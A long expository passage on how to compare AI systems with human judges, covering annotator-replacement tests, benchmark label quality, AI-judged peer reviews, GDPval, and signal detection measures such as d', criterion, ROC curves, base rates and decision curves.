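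The tester then works out two advantage probabilities. The model's is the share of items on which it did at least as well as the person, and the person's is the share on which they did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. If the model is closer to the others on 20 items out of 100, the person is closer on 15, and they tie on 65, the model's advantage probability is 0.85 and the person's is 0.80. (A figure of 0.85 sounds like a rout, but most of it is ties.)

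A model is cheaper than a person, so the test subtracts a cost allowance, ε, from the person's probability. The model beats that person if its own probability is significantly higher than the result. In the example, a five-point lead on 100 items is significant with an allowance of 0.1 (p < 0.01) but not without one. The allowance can therefore determine whether the model wins, so a tester should set it before seeing the data.

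The tester repeats this for each annotator and corrects for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators the model beats. The model passes if this rate is at least 0.5, so with three annotators it has to beat two.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, prompting them in four ways. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. That is an easy standard to meet with so many combinations, but the models, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind today's.

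### Swapping one label in a panel

In many datasets, different people labeled different items. In November, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) published a test for such datasets in *ALTRA-TEST*. By their count, 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of earlier tests.

Their method draws a random sample of items and, for each item, a panel of human labels, normally three. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and computes alpha again. The model passes if any loss of agreement is reliably smaller than a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the tester is willing to accept:

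ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

R_h is the agreement among the people, so 1 − R_h is their disagreement. The constant c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the tester will accept, and its default is 0.1. The panel size is k, and k_c is the calibration panel size, for which the tester chose c. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, and the allowed loss at the calibration panel size is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. In a panel twice as large, one label has about half as much influence, so the allowed loss falls to 0.02.

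To allow for sampling error, the method repeats the draw several hundred times. The model passes if the change in agreement plus the margin is above zero in at least 95% of the draws. On SummEval, a set of summary ratings, human agreement was 0.60. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel raised it to 0.65, while adding GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, a drop larger than the margin.

The margin is widest where people agree least, so a model that guesses could pass the test there. In a panel of three, a model that labels at random belongs to two of the three pairs, so it should cut agreement by about two thirds. If human agreement is 0.60, the loss is 0.40 and the model fails. If human agreement is 0.05, the loss is only about 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random labeling began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend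 using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

Across 18 models, 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset passed. When each model used its best prompting technique, 95 passed. The second figure is slightly inflated because each model got up to five attempts at the same items. However, 11 of the models were small ones with open weights, which may have lowered both figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

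Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90 and fell to 0.61 with the best model on the panel. A model's pass on one task is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on another.

In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised the panel's agreement. It may have done this by giving more typical answers than the people did, rather than better ones. If most annotators wrongly label a certain phrase an insult, a model that makes the same mistake raises agreement, and a model that labels the phrase correctly lowers it. Passing either test shows that a system agrees with the panel, but not that the panel is right.

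One dataset of small photographs has a separate answer key, against which the average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is some evidence that the test works where people are nearly always right, but not that it works where they share a misconception.

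A model can also match the panel as a whole but match some of its members poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all the annotators together. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed, all three in the Latinx group.

### Benchmark labels that people reject

Some benchmarks give each item a single "correct" label that few people ever checked. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, humor and morality, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people's answers matched the official label 69.7% of the time.

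The match between people's answers and the benchmark labels was 88% on simple ethical questions but only 45% on judging whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would have given 50%. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labeled "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on average on a scale from 0 (unsupportive) to 100 (supportive).

A system that scored 90% on that task would appear twice as good as people, even though it had mostly learned to agree with the label writer. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to convert ratings on a scale into right and wrong answers, and some of the mismatches may be mild. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the label or the people are wrong. On a question of fact, the label could be right and most people mistaken. But on whether a remark sounds supportive, it is hard to see what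 would make the label right if most people disagree with it.

For subjective tasks, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a system with the full distribution of human answers. They also distinguish "human-level" performance, which means equal accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which includes similar doubts and errors. A system that gives one confident answer where people split evenly might reach human level on a benchmark without being human-like.

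### AI peer reviews, with an AI as the judge

Longer work, such as a review of a scientific paper, may have no correct label, so testers often use blind preference instead. In October 2026, King and Worthington reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of unpublished papers were better than those of well-paid experts "by every measure we could construct".

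The human reviews were unusually strong. The 134 reviews covered 124 papers and came from a Harvard service that pays specialists to comment on drafts. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5, another company's model, then compared each human review with the AI review of the same paper, once in each order. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

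According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won all 132 decided pairs, and the other two pairs had no consistent winner. Bias in the judge might partly explain such a lopsided score. King and Worthington note that AI models can prefer text by other AI models and can overrate fluent but generic reviews.

As a human check, three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing which review was the AI's. They chose the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgments, so the result is unlikely to be just one model's bias toward another's prose. But 30 judgments are too few to establish that GPT-5.5 can replace an editor. For the alternative annotator test, at least three editors would each have to judge 50 or more pairs.

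The editors hadn't read the papers, and GPT-5.5 based its main overall ranking on the reviews alone. A judge who hasn't read the paper can tell whether a criticism is clear and specific, but often can't tell whether it is true. In a later check, GPT-5.5 also received the papers and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

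An audit of the reviews' claims is stronger evidence because it depends less on taste. It found that the papers contradicted 57 of 1,039 claim assessments for the AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). The AI in this audit had no web access, so it couldn't have gained its advantage by looking things up. But the audit didn't count unverifiable claims as errors, and a review full of safe but trivial remarks would do well.

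Erz (2026) relays three further objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. A language model wrote the dimensions on which the reviews were compared, nobody checked them against dimensions that people chose, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The first two objections apply mostly to the topic-by-topic scores. The third applies to the editors' votes and is serious, because a specialist is most likely to notice that an impressive suggestion wouldn't work.

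These reviews are meant to improve papers, but King and Worthington didn't measure whether they did. A stronger test would randomly assign authors one kind of review or the other and have specialists assess the revised papers. For now, the study supports the claim that the AI's reviews are more persuasive to informed readers and contain fewer demonstrable errors.

### GDPval

OpenAI uses blind preference on a much larger scale in GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. It covers 44 occupations from nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In the original design, people experienced in an occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

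GDPval's headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have come out since, but OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't include a GDPval score, as EconoTimes noted in October.

If ties count as successes, two equally good professionals would each score above 50%. For example, if 20% of their comparisons were ties, each would score 60%. Gemini's 67.3% would therefore be a clear lead if ties were rare, but only parity if they made up 34.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.5's score is less ambiguous, because the professional's work was better in only 15.1% of comparisons.

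The score doesn't show how bad those losses were. A brief with slightly clumsy wording and a brief that cites a nonexistent case each count as one loss. OpenAI also acknowledges that GDPval covers only one-shot tasks, in which the model gets full instructions and submits a single piece of work. Many jobs involve finding out what a client wants and revising several drafts, so a high score is weaker evidence of how well a model would do those jobs.

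OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business use of its most capable models grew faster in departments where GDPval scores had risen more. The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.15 by the standard test). Even a strong correlation would not show that the models' work is correct, because people may use the models more before anyone has checked it.

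## Separating discrimination from threshold

A radiologist who starts flagging more scans will find more cancers and raise more false alarms without getting any better at reading scans. Signal detection theory gives separate numbers for a judge's discrimination and threshold.

Engineers developed signal detection theory for electronic signals, and psychologists soon applied it to people. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), Tanner and Swets studied how observers detect a light against a uniformly lit background. They treated "I saw it" as a decision as well as a report of what reached the eye. Their companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), describes two experiments in which observers tended toward the behavior that would maximize their expected gain. Green and Swets set out the theory and its uses in the textbook *Signal detection theory and psychophysics*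 (1966).

### Two distributions and a cut-off

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of a doctor who tests for glaucoma, an eye disease, by measuring the pressure in the eye. In the example, normal eyes have readings between 0 and 40, and eyes with glaucoma have readings between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 can only come from an eye with glaucoma, but a reading of 25 could come from either. The doctor has to choose a cut-off, say 30, and count every reading at or above it as positive.

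Some normal eyes will have readings above 30 (false alarms), and some diseased eyes will have readings below 30 (misses). If the doctor lowers the cut-off to 20, some misses become hits and some correct rejections become false alarms. No cut-off eliminates both kinds of error while the two distributions overlap. To do that, the doctor would need a measurement that better separates normal eyes from diseased ones.

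Most judgments aren't based on a single measured quantity, but signal detection theory assumes that a judge still reduces each case to a single amount of evidence and says yes when it passes a cut-off. An AI system's evidence may be a score that testers can read directly, but for a person they usually have to work backwards from the hits and false alarms.

Swets and colleagues also give an example from breast cancer. A radiologist who acts whenever the chance of cancer is at least 5% might have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the same radiologist acts at 2%, the rates might become 95% and 50%. At the lower threshold, the radiologist would find 15 more cancers among 100 women who have the disease and give 30 more false alarms among 100 women who don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy would fall from 80% to 72.5%, although the radiologist reads the scans equally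 well at both thresholds.

### Calculating d′ and c

The two standard measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. If both distributions of evidence are bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks, and guessing gives a d′ of 0. The criterion c is the distance from the point halfway between the peaks to the cut-off. A positive c means that the judge says yes sparingly, and a negative c means that the judge says it freely. (Psychologists usually call d′ "sensitivity", the word that medical papers use for the hit rate.)

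In the breast cancer example, d′ is 1.68 at the stricter threshold and 1.64 at the more lenient one, so discrimination barely changes. The criterion moves from 0 to −0.82.

Three imaginary judges take a test on which half the cases are positive:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 10% | 85% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Judge B | 90% | 20% | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
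| Judge C | 98% | 28% | 85% | 2.64 | −0.74 |

For Judge A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Subtracting gives a d′ of 2.12, and half the sum with its sign reversed gives a c of +0.22. Judge B has the same two distances the other way round. A and B are equally good at telling the cases apart, and if A said yes a little more readily, A would have exactly B's rates. (Their tie in accuracy depends on the even split, and it breaks when positives are rare.)

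Judge C discriminates better than A or B but loses accuracy by saying yes too readily. With the cut-off halfway between the peaks, C would have a hit rate of about 91% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%, so it would get about 91% of cases right. The same change would improve A's and B's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Someone who knew only C's accuracy might spend months trying to improve its discrimination when it only needed a different cut-off.

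Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a real case much like Judge C in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They gave 19 AI models 198 portraits, a third of them real photographs and the rest AI-generated, and compared the results with those of 1,667 adults who had each judged 20 portraits from the same collection. When real and AI-generated portraits were weighted equally, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%, and adults in their twenties averaged 88.5%.

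The model flagged all 132 AI-generated portraits, but also 15 of the 66 real photographs. Its d′ was 3.41, compared with 2.33 for the young adults, and its c was −0.97, compared with close to 0 for them. With a neutral cut-off, a judge with a d′ of 3.41 would score about 96%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower d′ of 3.13 but scored 92.8%, because its c of +0.44 was closer to neutral.

The d′ of 3.41 is an uncertain estimate. A hit rate of 100% has an infinite z, so Kim and colleagues used a common correction that adds half a case to the number of yeses and one to the total, turning 132 out of 132 into 132.5 out of 133. If the model had missed a single AI-generated portrait, its d′ would have been about 3.0.

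The correction also limits people's d′ more than the models', because each person judged so few portraits. Someone who got all 20 right would have a d′ of 3.38, slightly below the model's, so the young adults' average is probably too low. I expect the model would still lead if people took a longer test, but by less.

The same arithmetic can show what a training course changed. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to answer "AI" more often. Their discrimination (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their threshold (c) moved by a non-significant 0.12 toward answering "AI" (p = 0.230). Most of their improvement seems to have come from better discrimination.

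### The ROC curve and the area under it

By moving the cut-off, a judge can trade hits against false alarms without any change in d′. The ROC curve plots every combination the judge can reach, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. The letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from radar. These are some points on the curves of the three judges:

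| False-alarm rate | Hit rate of Judges A and B | Hit rate of Judge C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 62% |
| 5% | 68% | 84% |
| 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 20% | 90% | 96% |
| 28% | 94% | 98% |

Judges A and B are at two points on the same curve. Judge C's curve is above theirs everywhere, so C would find more of the positive cases than A or B at any given false-alarm rate. A judge who guesses falls on the diagonal, where the share of positive cases found equals the false-alarm rate.

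The area under the curve (AUC) sums up discrimination across all the cut-offs. With two bell curves of equal width, it depends only on d′:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a distance back into a rate. The area is 0.93 for Judges A and B and 0.97 for Judge C.

In the prostate study, the 62 radiologists' hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 41% imply a d′ of about 1.51, a c of about −0.53 and an AUC of about 0.86. PI-CAI-2B had the same AUC in the international group. The match is rough, because the radiologists' rates come from different scans and the formula assumes equal widths, but it supports the suspicion that much of the AI's lead came from the difference in thresholds.

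The area can also reveal discrimination that doesn't show in a system's yes-or-no answers. In pilot work for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized at most 14% of its own messages as AI-written. But ranking the messages by its confidence ratings gave an area between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. People had an area of 0.82 in a separate experiment with the same messages. The model's ratings therefore contained about as much information as people's, and a different cut-off would have let its answers reflect more of it.

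A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an area under the ROC curve between 0.20 and 0.34. An area below 0.5 means that human messages tended to look more like AI to the model than AI messages did. Changing the cut-off can't correct that. A bias toward answering "human" can lower the hit rate, but it can't reverse the ranking because it affects both kinds of message alike.

### When the two distributions have different widths

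The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for positive and negative cases, which is often untrue. Some tumors are obvious and others barely visible, while healthy scans may look much more alike.

Suppose that the evidence for negative cases has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for positive cases has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. One judge uses three different cut-offs:

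| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 63% | 2% | 2.33 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the judge appears to improve as the cut-off gets stricter. If a cautious machine and a lenient person both had these distributions, the machine would have a higher d′ even though it discriminates no better than the person.

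Testers can check for unequal widths by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at several cut-offs. Bell curves produce a straight line, and its slope, s, is the width of the negative distribution divided by the width of the positive one. Here s is 0.67. An adjusted measure of discrimination is:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

It gives 1.96 at all three cut-offs. But calculating it requires the slope, which a single pair of rates can't provide.

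Testers can measure the AUC without assuming any shape for the distributions, because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases. But it also covers parts of the curve that nobody would use. Two judges with different slopes can have curves that cross, so that one finds more cancers at a false-alarm rate of 5% and the other finds more at 40%. The judge whose curve has the larger area under it may then be the worse choice for a clinic that can't tolerate many false alarms.

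### Comparing a person's point with a machine's curve

An AI system that scores each case produces a whole ROC curve, because testers can apply any cut-off afterwards, while a person who answers yes or no produces a single point. *Human Versus Machine* (2021), a review of how medical studies compare the two, identifies several methods that can make people look worse than they are.

In one of them, testers join people's points to the corners of the graph with straight lines and treat the result as a human ROC curve. If they did this with Judge A alone, the area would be 0.85, although A's real curve has an area of 0.93. A system with an area of 0.90 would appear to beat A but be worse at telling the cases apart. Adding people helps only a little if they all work at similar thresholds, as colleagues in one profession tend to, because the ends of the curve are still missing.

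Testers can get a fuller curve from people by asking how confident they are in each answer. Counting only "definitely yes" as a yes gives one point, counting "probably yes" as well gives another, and so on down the scale. Radiologists' suspicion scores from 1 to 5 can provide points in the same way.

Another faulty method is to average several people's hit rates and false-alarm rates and plot the result as a typical person. Suppose that two readers both have a d′ of 2.12, but one is very strict and the other very lenient. A machine has a d′ of only 1.70:

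| | False-alarm rate | Readers' hit rate | Machine's hit rate at the same false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reader | 2% | 53% | 36% |
| Lenient reader | 50% | 98% | 96% |
| Average of the two | 26% | 76% | 85% |

The machine is worse than either reader but better than their average. This is possible because an ROC curve of this kind bows upward, so the midpoint of a straight line between two points on the curve lies below it. At a false-alarm rate of 26%, either reader would have a hit rate of 93%.

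I chose an extreme pair. For Judges A and B, who differ much less, the average point has a d′ of 2.07 instead of 2.12, which hardly matters. But the error always favors the machine, and it grows as people's thresholds differ more. It may also affect the rates for the 62 radiologists, because those rates describe them as a group.

Averaging each person's d′ avoids most of the problem if each person has judged enough cases. Testers can also fit one curve through everyone's points, as statisticians do when combining studies of a diagnostic test.

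A simpler method is to set the machine's cut-off so that its false-alarm rate equals a person's, and then compare hit rates. *Human Versus Machine* considers this kind of matching the most informative of the common methods, though it notes that researchers still choose where to match. To support a claim about how the system will perform in use, developers should also set the cut-off using cases outside the test. If they pick the best point on the curve after seeing the test answers, the machine gets an advantage that no person in the test had.

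### Whether the theory fits language models

Signal detection theory describes a judge whose cut-off can change while the evidence stays the same. Language models fit this description quite well in some experiments and badly in others.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. On the When2Call test, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, when cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were weighted equally. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The models were about equally good at telling the two kinds of case apart, but Gemma needed to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

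Values of c from ordinary tests are hard to compare because c depends on how clear-cut each test's positive and negative cases are. Dong and colleagues therefore built a set of 1,880 questions with a fixed scale. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise, and a rule scores how much the tool would help. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The slope of a model's yes-rate against this score measures its discrimination, and the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50% measures its criterion.

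In a test of 44 open models, discrimination generally rose with size within a family, but the criterion showed no such pattern across families. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. A buyer who has tuned a threshold for one release would have to check it again for the next.

The researchers then tried to change the criterion alone by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. On When2Call, steering one of the Mistral models raised the share of cases in which it called the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered its c from +0.39 to −0.13. However, they had considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so discrimination stayed nearly constant partly because of that selection.

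A follow-up experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, then tested them on new questions. The criterion moved toward acting in all four, and discrimination didn't change significantly in any. On the five outside tests where the researchers could measure AUC, it stayed within 0.02 of its starting value. Accuracy mostly rose where a model had been too cautious and often fell where it had been too eager, as the theory predicts. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy on the new questions by 17 to 24 points and moved both discrimination and criterion, but the gain in discrimination didn't carry over reliably to the outside tests.

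Some of the results fit the theory less well. A judge who weighs evidence should say yes more often as the evidence gets stronger, but these models responded to whether a tool would help or harm and hardly at all to how much. Reversing the question so that "No" meant acting showed that, in four of 16 models, apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No". A model's criterion on these questions also did not predict its criterion on When2Call (r = −0.01), so a model that is cautious on one task may not be cautious on another.

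### Moving a model's threshold

Instructions can shift a model's threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged whether material was safe, first under a strict set of rules and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Lenient rules should move verdicts in that direction, but the shift doesn't show whether the models told safe from unsafe equally well under both sets of rules.

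A way to correct lenient judges would be useful. *OSReward* (2026) reports that most AI judges of computer-using agents accept too much, and that two thirds of all their errors are approvals of unfinished tasks.

Developers sometimes think of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, as another way to move the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this idea on three small models. Each answered 8,000 trivia and general knowledge questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. The positive cases were the model's own correct answers, and the negative cases were its wrong ones. The evidence was the average log-probability the model gave the words of its answer.

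Cacioli had registered the prediction that, over the normal range of temperatures, the criterion (c) would move and the AUC would stay the same. But both rose between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the AUC by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and the set of questions. The models also gave fewer correct answers. On one set of questions, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Base fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, even though its AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857.

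This happened because temperature changes the answers themselves. A radiologist who becomes more cautious still looks at the same scans, but a model at a higher temperature writes different answers, so it has different cases to sort. Many of the extra mistakes probably had unlikely wordings that were easy to tell from correct answers. The model hadn't learned anything. A developer who wants to move only the threshold should keep the temperature fixed and apply a new cut-off to the scores.

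Prompts didn't work well either. When Cacioli told the two instruction-tuned models to be conservative, they refused about a tenth of the questions, and their discrimination fell by more than their criterion moved. Instructions affected the safety judges more clearly, perhaps because those models were applying a written standard to someone else's material.

The two bell curves had unequal widths for all three models, with slopes between about 0.5 and 0.9. Human memory tests typically give about 0.8. The ordinary d′ would therefore be unreliable here, but Cacioli's adjusted values also have a problem. At a temperature of 1.0, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a d_a of 1.97 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 1.39, and Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better. But Mistral's AUC was lower, 0.713 compared with 0.773, and in theory a d_a of 1.97 should correspond to an AUC of about 0.92. (Given its definition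 of s, the paper also puts s in front of the wrong term in the formula for d_a.) I would trust the AUC, which doesn't depend on fitting bell curves, and disregard the ranking by d_a.

A human check found that the scoring had also marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong, mainly because the lists of acceptable answers were incomplete or the models were wordy. This makes the models look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are. The models were also small and are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of temperature may well be more general, since any model that writes its own answers can write different ones when the temperature changes.

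Laubrock's main experiment found that further training can raise or lower discrimination. It compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants. The further training lowered discrimination (d′) by 0.34 on average when the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. But it improved the answers of several base models that had done badly at judging whether statements containing "not" were true.

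Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states could usually separate the cases well in both tasks, even where the models' answers couldn't. A low d′ in the answers therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. A parity claim still depends on the answers, because a hospital or school will act on what the system reports.

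## Applying the real base rate and the real costs

Judges A and B both got 85% of cases right on a test where half the cases were positive. In real screening, positives are usually much rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the base rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose that A and B keep their hit rates and false-alarm rates but move to work where 1% of cases are positive. Out of 1,000 cases, 10 are positive and 990 negative:

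| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 | 9 |
| Misses | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 99 | 198 |
| Correct rejections | 891 | 792 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 80.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 4.3% |

A flags 80% of the 10 positive cases and 10% of the 990 negative ones. Of its 107 flags, 8 are right, or 7.5%. B makes 207 flags, of which 9 are right. Neither judge has changed, but A now leads by almost ten points in accuracy because nearly all the cases are negative and B wrongly flags twice as many of them.

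Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate p:

positive predictive value = (p × hit rate) / (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

The calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 8 for A and 4.5 for B. On the balanced test, the odds start at 1 to 1, so a flag from A raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same flag raises them only to 8 to 99.

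Cancer rates in the prostate study's three groups of patients differed enough to change how often a radiologist's flag would be right. If the 62 radiologists' hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 41% held in every group, 48% of their flags would be right in the international group, 31% in Stockholm and 8% in London.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. At a base rate of 1%, someone who never flags anything is right 99% of the time, more often than either A or B. To be more accurate than that, a judge must have more hits than false alarms, which happens for A only when the base rate is above 11%, and for B only when it is above 18%.

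But someone who never flags anything misses every cancer. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, though in screening they rarely are.

### Finding the best threshold

Suppose that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, with each harm measured against the correct decision on the same case. Flagging a case risks a false alarm, and clearing it risks a miss. Flagging is better when the chance that the case is positive, multiplied by the harm of a miss, is greater than the chance that it is negative, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm.

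Combining this with Bayes' rule gives a threshold for the evidence. The judge should flag a case when its likelihood ratio is above:

(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such evidence is among positive cases than among negative ones. Here the threshold is 99 × 1/20, or 4.95. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is e raised to the power d′ × c, so the best criterion is:

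c = ln(4.95) / d′ = 1.60 / 2.12 = 0.75

A's criterion is +0.22 and B's is −0.22, so both flag too readily for this work. The table counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 20:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 2 | 99 | 139 |
| Judge B | 9 | 1 | 198 | 218 |
| A or B with c at 0.75 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 34 | 110 |
| Never flagging | 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 |

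With these costs, using B does more harm than using no judge. At the best threshold, A or B would miss almost four of the ten positive cases, but the drop in false alarms would outweigh those misses.

Judge C, which discriminates better than the other two, would cost 281 at the threshold it used on the test. At its best threshold, about 0.61, it would cost 75, less than A or B would cost at any threshold. A buyer who compared the three judges at their test thresholds would reject the best one. It makes more sense to choose the best threshold for each judge before comparing costs.

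The best threshold for real work can also give low accuracy on a balanced test, so a person who considers how bad each error is during the test can get a poor mark for doing the right thing. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and half the cases are positive, the best criterion for A and B is −1.41. They would then flag almost every positive case and about 64% of the negative ones, for an accuracy of 68%.

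### Comparing judges when people disagree about the costs

Few people can say exactly how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer, and patients and doctors may give different answers. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to compare judges over a range of answers. They start from the threshold probability, p_t, the chance of disease at which someone would be indifferent between acting and not acting. A person who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should act at any probability above 1/21, or 4.8%.

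The net benefit of a judge is:

net benefit = hits/n − false alarms/n × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of cases, and p_t/(1 − p_t) is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, A's net benefit per 1,000 cases is 8 − 99/20, or about 3. Using A is therefore about as good as finding three of the ten positive cases with no false alarms. Never flagging a case has a net benefit of 0 by definition.

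| False alarms as bad as one miss | Judge A | Judge B | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.9 | −10.8 | −89.0 |
| 20 | 3.1 | −0.9 | −39.5 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 5.0 | −9.8 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Plotting these figures against p_t produces a decision curve for each judge. A is better than B until a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better after that. People who put the ratio between 20 and 50 can therefore agree on A without agreeing on the ratio. If their answers ranged from 50 to 200, they would first have to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 99.

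The crossing point of 99 is also where Judge C ties with A and B. On the balanced test, one extra hit made up for one extra false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 negative cases for every positive one, so the same difference in rates produces 99 extra false alarms for each extra hit. Judges with equal accuracy on a balanced test are therefore equally valuable at that base rate only for someone who considers a miss exactly 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

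Net benefit gives every miss the same weight, although missing a slow-growing tumor is very different from missing an aggressive one, and it ignores what the judge costs to employ. It also has to use the real base rate. A decision curve from a test set with 50% positives can lead people to choose the wrong judge if the base rate is different where the system will work.

### People miss more when targets are rare

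So far, A and B have kept the same hit rates while the base rate fell from 50% to 1%, but people generally miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for targets in a task modeled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did.

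*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low base rate, most often 2% to 5%, and one near 50%. People's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, but their discrimination didn't change reliably. The data didn't show a smaller shift among professionals than among novices.

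The figure of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. In many experiments, people were also told after every image whether they had been right, which made the shift larger. Radiologists and baggage screeners seldom get such prompt feedback.

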